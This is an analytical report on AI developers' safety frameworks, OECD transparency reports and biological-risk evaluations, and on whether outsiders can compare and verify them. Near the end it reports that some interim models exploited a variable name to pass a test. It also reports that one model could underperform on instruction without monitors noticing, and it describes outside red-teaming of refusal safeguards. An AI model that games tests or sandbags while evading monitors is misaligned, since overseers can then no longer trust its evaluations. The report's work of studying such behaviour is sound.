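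A company might stay away because it thinks the questionnaire duplicates its other reports, because it dislikes the G7's approach, or because it has something to hide. The list doesn't show which reason applies. Meta and xAI have not taken part even though the questionnaire takes only three to four hours, the OECD publicly recognises participants, and their main competitors have submitted reports. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could take good reports into account when they award contracts or funding. That might work better than a logo, but only if someone reads the reports before making those decisions.

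### Do small firms help or hinder comparison?

Participation has grown mostly among organisations that few people would think of as AI developers. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026, if the unnamed entry is Google's. Another 19 reported for the first time in 2026, and Cohere was the only Seoul signatory among them. No French organisations took part in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. Five Seoul signatories reported each year, so their share of the reports fell from a fifth to a seventh.

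The OECD wanted this growth, and it has some value. Many people encounter AI through a product that a smaller company has built on someone else's model. Whoever connects an agent to patients' records or a law firm's documents decides how much harm it could do, and the developer's system card may not cover that decision. Small firms also tended to answer the questions directly in the first round. Someone choosing between two suppliers of medical software could learn more from the suppliers' reports than from anything OpenAI has written.

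The extra reports do little to hinder comparisons between frontier developers, because a reader comparing OpenAI with Anthropic can ignore the Paris metro's report. Aggregate figures are a bigger problem. A reader told that 20 of 26 organisations can identify risks from agents learns nothing about the few companies whose agents could do the most damage, unless the OECD gives separate figures for them.

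Wider participation does the most harm to the questions themselves. The OECD has to write a form that a preparatory school can complete, and has put much of its effort since 2025 into making it simpler for small and medium-sized firms. Few questions can both suit a school and reveal whether a company would notice a model sabotaging its research. A question precise enough to assess a frontier developer, such as how many times testers got past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, would baffle most participants. Wider participation therefore makes frontier developers harder to compare, but only because the OECD has chosen to ask everyone broadly the same questions.

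The OECD could avoid the problem without turning anybody away by adding a short section for developers of the most capable models, since version 2.0 already sorts organisations by role. These developers could list the models their answers cover, name the severe risks they test for, give the latest results and identify any part of the report that an outsider has audited. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues recommended disclosing audits and letting readers filter reports by an organisation's size and role. Visitors to the stored copy of the list from November can search by keyword, country and reporting period, but they need to know the companies' names to find the developers of frontier models.

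## Did the Seoul signatories publish safety frameworks, and what do they say?

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework by March 2025, counting a draft from xAI. At the end of that year, six signatories had published nothing, and IBM and Samsung had published documents that only partly matched their promises. Most of the twelve frameworks set thresholds and describe safeguards, but leave the company a lot of room to decide what to do when a model reaches a threshold. Several of the largest developers have since weakened their promises to stop, and some have revised their frameworks without giving clear reasons.

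### Who published, and when

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had detailed frameworks by August 2024, according to METR, so they had little left to do to meet the Seoul deadline. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with frameworks. The fourth was not one of the sixteen original signatories and was probably Magic, which signed in February 2025.

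METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, so most of the others published in the next six months. The count doesn't establish whether every company met the 10 February deadline, but none of the twelve was more than a few weeks late, unless xAI's draft doesn't qualify as a framework.

| Signatory | First framework | Position when last checked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Version 3.4 by July 2026 |
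| OpenAI | By August 2024 | Version 2, from April 2025, still current in June 2026 |
| Google | By August 2024 | Version 3.1, from April 2026 |
| Magic | Probably by September 2024 | Published (December 2025) |
| Meta | By March 2025 | Version 2, from April 2026 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | By March 2025 | Published (December 2025) |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | August 2025 version still current in June 2026 |
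| IBM, Samsung | Related documents by March 2025 | No full framework (December 2025) |
| Mistral AI, Zhipu AI | None | Nothing published (June 2026) |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | None | Nothing published (December 2025) |

The December 2025 entries come from METR's list of frameworks. The June 2026 entries come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large AI companies, seven of them Seoul signatories. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for much stronger controls on advanced AI.

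How many signatories kept their promise depends on what counts as a framework. METR included xAI's draft among the twelve, labelled as such. It listed IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories failed to keep the promise, which matches METR's list only if IBM and Samsung are counted among the eight. This stricter count is closer to the Seoul text, which called for frameworks focused on severe risks, though Samsung's on-device models may pose few such risks.

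The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, was stricter still. It graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline and judged that ten had missed at least one part of the promise. The ten included xAI and Meta, which METR counts as having published. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

None of the three Chinese signatories has published the framework it promised in Seoul, as far as these lists show. This is odd in the case of Zhipu, which the Future of Life Institute calls Z.ai, because the company does not seem hostile to safety or to answering questions. Its chief executive signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and the company answered the institute's long survey about its safety practices. It has also signed a Chinese set of AI safety commitments.

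Mistral objected after the institute gave it a failing grade overall. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that its models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them, so its customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everybody. This may be a fair complaint about some of the institute's 37 indicators, but it doesn't explain Mistral's missing framework. The Seoul commitments don't exempt open models, and Meta, which has released many of them, wrote a framework that considers open release.

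### What most frameworks contain

METR compared the twelve frameworks in March 2025 and again in December, looking for nine elements that it had found in the earliest ones.

| Element | March 2025, of 12 | December 2025, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| How the company will update the framework | 12 | 12 |
| Safeguards on released models | 11 | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 10 | 12 |
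| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 | 11 |
| Thresholds based on a model's abilities | 9 | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | 7 |

The elements near the top of the table are mostly things a company would do anyway. Any company that spends heavily on training a model wants to stop people stealing it. The rarer elements could be harder on a company, because they might delay a product or reveal something unwelcome. For example, if testers use clumsy prompts, or don't give a model the tools that a determined criminal would, the model will look safer than it is. As the last row shows, five of the twelve frameworks do not commit the company to avoiding this mistake.

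METR's counts also give a rough idea of how many companies kept the central Seoul promises. According to METR's December version, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia set no thresholds based on abilities. This might not break their commitments, because the Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold. The gaps on halting are harder to excuse. All the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, yet Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI have no conditions for halting development, and Cohere, Magic and Nvidia have none for halting release.

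The frameworks also cover different risks. Nearly all include biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many include the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. G42 covers only the first two. Cohere, which sells to businesses, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Its customers probably ask about these harms, but they are not the severe risks that the governments in Seoul had in mind.

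METR records whether an element is present but does not grade it, so it can count a framework in which a company says it "may" halt a release alongside one in which a company says it will.

### Two thresholds for the same risk

Anthropic and Google each set a threshold for models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table compares Anthropic's threshold, as METR quoted it in March 2025, with the one in version 3.0 of Google's framework, from later that year.

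| Part of the threshold | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with a basic scientific or technical background | People with low to medium resources |
| What their results are compared with | What they could do with the online resources of 2023 | What they could do without generative AI |
| Time and money | Funding and up to a year | Not stated |
| What the model helps them do | Obtain, produce or deploy a weapon | Cause extra harm in "reference scenarios" |
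| How much is too much | "Significantly" helps | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" |

A researcher could test whether a model meets Anthropic's threshold by giving one group of science graduates the model and another group only what was online in 2023, setting both the same harmless stand-in for a weapons task, and comparing how far each got. The researcher would still have to decide how large a difference is significant, because Anthropic doesn't specify this.

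To apply Google's threshold, they would also need to know which scenarios Google uses and how much harm counts as severe. Google's approach has one advantage in principle, which is that expected harm reflects both how likely an attack is and how many people it would hurt. That is closer to what most people care about than whether a student gets better at laboratory work. But outsiders can't calculate expected harm without numbers or scenarios. If each company announced that its model was below its own threshold, nobody outside could tell which model was less dangerous.

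Some companies give numbers for what they mean by a severe outcome. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For xAI, a catastrophe starts at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 300 people would therefore meet xAI's threshold but probably not OpenAI's.

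xAI's precise thresholds do not make its framework the stricter one. The institute found that xAI does not tie them to particular safeguards or name anyone with the authority to act on them, and one of the institute's reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

The most detailed ratings come from SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management. Semafor reported on SaferAI's ratings in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (July 2025), and SaferAI staff published a fuller study that December. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who is in charge. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% (no mention)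 to 100% (an exemplary commitment).

The Future of Life Institute used a looser method. Seven experts read the evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave letter grades, without fixed weights for the indicators.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2026 (frameworks only) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
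| Google | 20% | C |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu AI | No framework | D- |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F |

The two ratings broadly agree on the order, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The institute also graded Zhipu, which has no framework, only slightly below xAI. The institute's reviewers gave Zhipu some credit for its safety team and the commitments it had signed.

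The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to learn how to manage risk, and they call the resulting standard "aspirational". They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best mark any company achieved on each criterion, which is a better guide to what companies could do now. That score is 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is largest for governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, but seven of the twelve frameworks do not mention internal audits.

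Other low scores are harder to fix. The median for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%, and companies mostly described ongoing research rather than safeguards they had ready. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, though that promise would be easy to write.

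The scores measure what companies promise in writing, not whether they keep those promises or whether their thresholds are any good. A company could earn credit for a threshold set so high that no model would reach it until it was too late. Companies with weaker models may also find it easier to make bold promises, since they are less likely to have to keep them. This could help explain why G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

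Google ranked below Meta because its framework relied more on words such as "may" and "if deemed necessary". That is a judgement about drafting, and other raters who considered a wider range of safety work have placed Google well ahead. But drafting matters a great deal in a document meant to let outsiders hold a company to its commitments.

The Midas Project, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute all want companies to do more, and Axios notes that the institute's panel includes several prominent people who are very worried about advanced AI. A less worried panel might have given higher grades, but it would still have found thresholds missing. Stelling and colleagues also published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of their scores, so a company that thinks its scores are unfair can point to specific errors.

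### Did companies explain their changes?

The Seoul signatories also promised to be open about changes to their approach, "including their reasons", in public updates. Few people noticed this promise at the time, but it is now one of the easiest to test because most leading developers have rewritten their frameworks.

Google and xAI both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were carrying out their study. In version 2.0, Google named three internal councils involved in overseeing its decisions. In version 3.0, it referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". It also changed "will" to "may" in its promise to update its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough. One threshold had been set at AI doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, and Google changed this to a "substantial" acceleration. A new provision lets Google consider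 how much risk its model adds beyond what competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

Google strengthened the framework in other ways. Version 3.0 covers harmful manipulation, and the Future of Life Institute credits the latest version, 3.1, with covering models that Google uses only internally. But readers had to compare the versions line by line to find out what Google had removed, and the Seoul promise should have spared them that work.

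The changes at xAI were more troubling. In its draft of February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to telling law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the final version, published in August, it said only that it "may" do these things. It also left out the draft's specific thresholds for a model's abilities. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The draft was not a promise, and xAI may have had good reasons to think its first thresholds were badly chosen. But it had a particular need to explain those reasons, because a company that removes a threshold just after its own model has passed it will look as if it changed its standards to suit itself.

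OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, its main revision, on 15 April 2025. According to METR's two studies, the first version covered cybersecurity, persuasion, models that act on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, but no longer persuasion or nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI also dropped a team effort to identify new kinds of risk, which Stelling and colleagues regard as a loss because the company had written that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

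OpenAI partly explained the exclusions. Its new framework sets out five tests that a risk must pass to be tracked, including that it is plausible, measurable and severe. But according to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI did not explain which tests the excluded risks had failed. Persuasion may have been excluded because it is hard to measure, or because its harm builds up slowly and people can undo it, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI had either reason in mind.

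OpenAI's second version also allows it to relax its safeguards in response to other developers' conduct. It may do so only if the change doesn't increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it publicly acknowledges the change, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'. These conditions are sensible, though OpenAI would still decide whether it had met them. The requirement to acknowledge the change publicly builds the Seoul duty to explain into the framework.

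Anthropic has revised its framework most often. METR lists nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them from 2026. The most important is version 3.0, from February 2026, in which Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. The policy now separates what Anthropic commits to from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models won't make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic itself commits to maintaining or improving its current protections.

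Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published extensive reasoning for this change and cite it as proof that companies can explain their decisions. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were more critical, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

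Both assessments can be right, because the duty to explain a change is separate from the duty to stop. It's less clear whether Anthropic broke the duty to stop, which is in paragraph IV of the Seoul text. The same text, in AGORA's copy, allows the signatories' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" to evolve, as long as they give reasons. Read literally, this lets a company abandon almost any commitment, including paragraph IV, if it explains why. The governments surely did not intend that. They gave the state of the science as the reason approaches might change, and a company that will pause only if its competitors do is responding to its competitors rather than to the science.

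### Has anyone reported on keeping to a framework?

In paragraph VII, the signatories promised to be open about how they implement their frameworks. Very few have done much more than publish them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks at all.

By METR's count, all twelve companies state some intention in their frameworks to hold themselves accountable, but only Anthropic and G42 firmly promised to have an outsider check whether they comply. G42 promised a yearly audit, and Anthropic promised a roughly yearly review only of whether it had followed its procedures. Anthropic's review could confirm that the right people received a report on time, but not that the report was correct.

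The Future of Life Institute recorded that two signatories, Anthropic and Meta, had put most of their policies and safeguards into effect, while three others, Google, OpenAI and xAI, were still doing so. The information on Anthropic came from the company's own answers to the institute's survey. Even if it is accurate, it does not show which safeguards are missing, and those might be the important ones.

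Anthropic's risk reports are the best example of a company accounting for its decisions. Since version 3.0, its policy has required one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. In each, Anthropic has to describe the specific ways its models might cause harm, assess the risk from its systems as a whole, and explain how it decided whether to continue developing and deploying them. The policy also provides for outsiders to review the reports. The reports go further than a system card because they cover the company's reasoning as well as a model's test results, and they come closer than anything else to the transparency that paragraph VII seems to require.

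The reports have two weaknesses. First, Anthropic writes them itself. The institute's reviewers liked the provision for outside review, but one still complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit". Second, Anthropic can more easily show that it has followed its policy when the policy no longer obliges it to stop. It has in effect replaced a promise to act in certain ways with a promise to explain its actions, so outsiders get more information but have less to hold it to.

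In version 2 of its framework, Meta similarly promises to publish "preparedness reports", to update them after a major incident and, where it considers this appropriate, to give authorities a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

### The case for letting frameworks change

Companies have a reasonable defence for revising their frameworks so often. Anthropic wrote its first one in September 2023, when nobody had much experience of testing models for dangerous abilities, so it was unlikely to get everything right. A company that sticks to a bad threshold may waste effort on a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the argument that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk, since staff who know that a certain finding will halt a project have an incentive to avoid finding it.

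They suggest that a framework can serve two purposes. It can help a company learn to manage risk, in which case vague and changeable wording does little harm. It can also let outsiders hold the company to account, which requires wording firm enough for them to tell when the company has broken it. They think current frameworks are better suited to the first purpose. The Seoul text called for the second, since signatories were to use their frameworks to demonstrate that they were acting responsibly.

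Another argument is that if one careful company pauses and its rivals carry on, the world may end up with the same dangerous models and one fewer careful company building them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage in this way. But every company can reason like this at once. If Google measures its risk against OpenAI's models and OpenAI adjusts its safeguards to match Google's, both can gradually become less careful without breaking their own rules.

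Changes in the science could justify some revisions, such as a new threshold for biological weapons or a decision to stop tracking a risk that turned out to be impossible to measure. They can't explain why Google no longer names the councils that oversee its decisions, or why xAI says only that it "may" call the police. Even where the science has changed, a company can list what it changed and why at the back of each new version, as software developers do.

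## Can an outsider compare the reports and check what they say?

Outsiders can compare and check the reports only to a limited extent. They can compare some test scores for models from different companies, but not the companies' judgments of how dangerous those models are. They can easily confirm that a document exists, but checking whether its contents are true is much harder. Apart from the companies' own statements, the best evidence comes from specialists who get access to a model before its release and publish what they find.

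### What the two tests require

For their reports to be comparable, companies must answer the same question, about the same kind of thing, at roughly the same time, and with measures that mean the same in each report. Missing one of these conditions can ruin a comparison. For example, if one company reports that its model answered 60% of questions about viruses correctly, and another reports that its model refused 60% of them, the figures aren't comparable because the first measures the model's knowledge and the second measures its caution.

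Checking can go to four levels, each harder than the one before:

1. The document exists.
2. It contains the items the company promised.
3. An outsider can examine the evidence for its claims.
4. The company acts as it says.

Most counts of system cards and frameworks, including those by Wang and colleagues and by METR, stop at level 2, so a company could get a perfect score on them even if its claims about its own model were wrong.

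Biological weapons are a good subject for both tests because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all name them as a severe risk and have set thresholds for them.

### Three thresholds that sound alike

OpenAI sets its lower threshold at "meaningful" help to a novice, Anthropic at a model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, and Google at extra expected harm "at severe scale". A reader cannot convert any of these thresholds into another.

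The baselines are a smaller problem, at least for OpenAI and Google. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. These baselines are similar because a novice in 2021 had no capable chatbot to consult. Anthropic's threshold, as METR quoted it in December 2025, includes no baseline.

The upper thresholds differ more in substance. OpenAI's covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, the upper threshold covers substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme that already has expert teams. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's if it greatly helped a single expert but added little to a programme that already had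 many.

Readers also have to keep up with new versions. In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic calls its levels CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, the latest version of Google's framework is the first that the company released without a press announcement.

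### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI and Anthropic both published system cards in the first days of September 2026, so the dates match, which is unusual. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the model as having reached "High", the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but not "Critical", the upper one. For the lower threshold, OpenAI used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a pass mark based on how well human experts did.

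| Test | Pass mark | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI concluded that the model had passed three of the four tests, but on the raw scores it passed only two. It passed the test of hands-on knowledge only because it refused many of the questions and OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer. That is a sensible precaution, since a model that refuses to answer may well know the answer. But a company that counted refusals as failures could have reported a lower result for the same model.

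Three of the pass marks are also less reliable because they are based on small groups of experts. Each is set at about the level that the best fifth of the group reached. The virology test used 36 virologists, the published protocols 19 scientists and the unpublished ones 12. In a group of 12, the scores of two or three people determine the mark. For the test of hands-on knowledge, OpenAI instead used the answer that experts most often gave to each question.

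GPT-6 Astra fell short on all four tests for the upper threshold. It came closest in predicting which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly, a skill that helps researchers design gene therapies. It scored 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. For the other three tests, OpenAI wrote that setting a pass mark was "difficult" and that it had relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI called all four marks preliminary. Readers can see how far the model fell below each mark, but they can't tell whether the marks are set at the right level.

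### What Anthropic and Google reported

Anthropic relies more on overall judgement. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, it treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also treats Mythos 5.1, the subject of the September card, as having reached CB-1.

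OpenAI and Anthropic each place their own model above the lower threshold but not the upper one, though a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would have called Mythos 5 "Critical". OpenAI's method is easier to follow because anyone can compare a score with a pass mark, but the test involves predicting how a virus shell assembles, which is far short of building a weapon. Anthropic's judgement addresses the danger more directly, but an outsider can't repeat it.

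Even the lower verdicts are not findings that a model has helped a novice. OpenAI wrote that it was treating its model as "High" as a precaution and that laboratory studies might change its assessment. Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Neither company had to prove the danger before acting. That is a reasonable way to handle a severe risk, but it means that "High" and "CB-1" each indicate something closer to a possible danger than a demonstrated one.

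A controlled trial with people would test the thresholds more directly than a quiz for the model. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with such a trial for biological weapons. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The trial is close to what Anthropic's threshold describes, but each group had only eight to ten people, so one unusually able participant could shift the result. A good plan on paper also doesn't show that its author could carry it out.

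Google divides its material differently, with full results in separate safety reports and summaries in model cards, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers biological weapons together with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. It dates from November 2025, ten months before the GPT-6 Astra card, so the two documents cover models of different generations. Google has also since replaced the framework under which it judged Gemini 3 Pro.

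### What the OECD answers add

The questionnaire makes the companies' reports easier to compare in form and timing than in substance. All three companies filed their first answers within four days of each other in April 2025. But OpenAI gave no values for its metrics, Anthropic mostly linked to its own website, and Google did not name its outside testers. A reader who wanted to know which company's model was more likely to help with a pathogen would have learned little from the answers except where to look next.

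The OECD lists more recent answers. It puts OpenAI's entry under the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic's under the second, although both went online on 2 October. Both companies have released new flagship models since then.

### One test, three scores

Companies could avoid many of these problems by using the same test. The virology test in OpenAI's card comes close. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses AI models for biological risks, wrote the test's 322 questions, and the large developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks scores on the test, lists 48% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 44% for OpenAI's o3 and 38% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores put all three companies on one scale, but o3 came out seven months before Opus 4.5, so the ranking partly reflects the models' ages.

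But even a shared test can produce different scores for the same model. OpenAI reported 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) leaves out refused questions, and its results imply a score of about 58% for the older GPT-6 Astra.

These figures are consistent once we account for how each tester treated refusals. The gap between OpenAI's two scores suggests that the model refused about 7.3% of the questions and tried to answer the other 92.7%. Dividing 55.8 by 92.7 gives about 60%, close to SecureBio's figure, so SecureBio broadly confirmed a score that OpenAI had published. Without this explanation, a reader who found 63% in one document and 58% in another might think they described two models, one noticeably better at virology.

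OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both scores, which makes the calculation possible. If a company publishes only one score and doesn't explain how it handled refusals, readers can't compare that score with any other company's, even on the same test.

### How much of this can a reader verify?

All of these system cards and frameworks exist, and readers can see that OpenAI's card contains most of what the sixth White House commitment called for. The evidence is harder for them to check. The table lists six statements from the biological example.

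| Statement | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Virologists averaged 22.1% on SecureBio's test | Yes, SecureBio reported the figure in its own paper |
| GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four tests for "High" | Yes, given OpenAI's scores, pass marks and treatment of refusals |
| It scored 41.4% on published lab protocols | Partly, since the original questions come from another laboratory's dataset but OpenAI rewrote them |
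| It scored 63.3% on hands-on knowledge | No, because OpenAI has not published the questions |
| Mythos 5 has not reached CB-2 | No, because this depends on Anthropic's judgement of many kinds of evidence |
| GPT-6.2 Astra refuses to help people evade checks on DNA orders | Yes, if the outsider is a specialist with access, as SecureBio was |

OpenAI is moving towards biology tests that outsiders can't repeat. It is retiring two of its tests for the upper threshold and has added three that use unpublished experimental data. For the GPT-6.2 card in November, it also used Bio-Probe, an exploratory test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the data as 21 private results from seven academics. A model cannot have memorised unpublished results during training, but readers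 have to take the score on trust.

A score can also be misleading in ways that an outsider could notice only by reading the full record of the test. In one of the tests that OpenAI is retiring, the model was given groups of five proteins and had to pick out those that would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell it that exactly one protein in each group would bind. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some interim versions of the model had worked this out from a variable name that included "single_true".

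Models might also do worse on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform in a test, could do so without its monitors detecting it. The company did not report that the model had done this in the biology tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the next model's scores on the lower biology tests fell slightly, and mentions deliberate underperformance, though more as a general worry than as a response to these scores. SecureBio's results for the same model were also mixed, with gains on virology and losses on molecular biology, and they neither confirm nor rule out deliberate underperformance.

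Outsiders have the least evidence on whether a company does what it says. Specialists can test the safeguards on a released model, but OpenAI also reports that it encrypts internal copies of GPT-6 Astra and monitors all their tool use, which nobody outside the company can confirm by using ChatGPT.

### What outside testers can add

Several organisations now test models independently, and companies include some of the results in their system cards. OpenAI's contents list for the GPT-6 Astra card includes sections on alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, and another on the institute's tests of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Anthropic reported that METR's testing of Mythos 5 was consistent with its own view that the model remained well below Anthropic's engineers at AI research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a METR report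 on abilities among the contents of Anthropic's November card.

A test that appears only in the company's card is weaker evidence than one the tester publishes separately, because the company controls how much of it readers see. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is an example of stronger evidence. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its own account on 2 December. OpenAI advised SecureBio on how to bring out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

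SecureBio could also test versions that the public never gets, including one with no biological safeguards. An ordinary user who asks a dangerous question usually learns only that the safeguards work. Testers need a version without them to find out what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

SecureBio's most important finding concerned requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests and also runs separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. With the filters off, earlier models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested refused only 2.1%. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused all of them.

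The filters blocked every request in this test, so a member of the public using the finished product would probably not have benefited from the gap. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter, because a jailbreak might get past the filters or OpenAI might turn them off for a trusted customer. The test led to a fix in the model before its release, not to a correction of anything OpenAI had already published. Even so, it is better evidence that checking works than another confirmed score would be, because an outsider found a serious weakness in a model OpenAI was about to launch, and the public can read about both the weakness and the repair.

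Testers can also test a model again after its launch. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes using harmless, ambiguous and high-risk questions to test the model's biological safeguards after its limited release. A good model should answer the harmless questions and refuse the high-risk ones. These tests come closest to checking a company's conduct because they are run on what customers receive.

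People without special access can still usefully assess a company's reasoning. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines how Anthropic reached its conclusion about that model's biological risk. The reviewers say that, as far as they know, the newest automated test for CB-2 dates from the card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May. A reader can reasonably ask whether tests designed for one model are hard enough for a stronger one released months later.

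Anthropic's regular risk reports give reviewers more to examine, but the company published the August 2026 report with redactions. Reviewers can check whether the argument in the public version is coherent, but they need the full text to judge whether the redacted passages support it.

### The case against publishing everything

Companies should not have to publish every question, prompt and transcript, because some of that material could help an attacker. A list of weak safeguards that the company has not yet fixed could also help one.

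Full disclosure can also spoil the tests. Once questions are public, they may end up in a model's training data, which would raise its score even if it had learned nothing useful. A company that wants a reassuring result could also train its model to refuse the published questions but still answer similar ones. SecureBio updated its virology test to make shortcuts harder, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. This suggests that shortcuts did not account for much of its score, but SecureBio needed a second version of the test to find that out.

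Confidential review with a published verdict partly answers this objection. A company can give an outside tester the model, the questions and the transcripts, and the tester can publish its conclusions without revealing anything that would help an attacker. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra takes roughly this approach. It says the model was poor at refusing one kind of request without explaining how to make such a request succeed.

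When an outside tester reports on a model, readers have to trust the tester instead of the company, and the tester usually depends on the company for access. A tester that expects to need access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks they scored promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference. A verdict such as "the safeguards are adequate" is of little use unless the tester also states which version it examined, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, and whether the company could change the text. SecureBio gives most of these details and reviewed its own work against a published standard for independent assessments.

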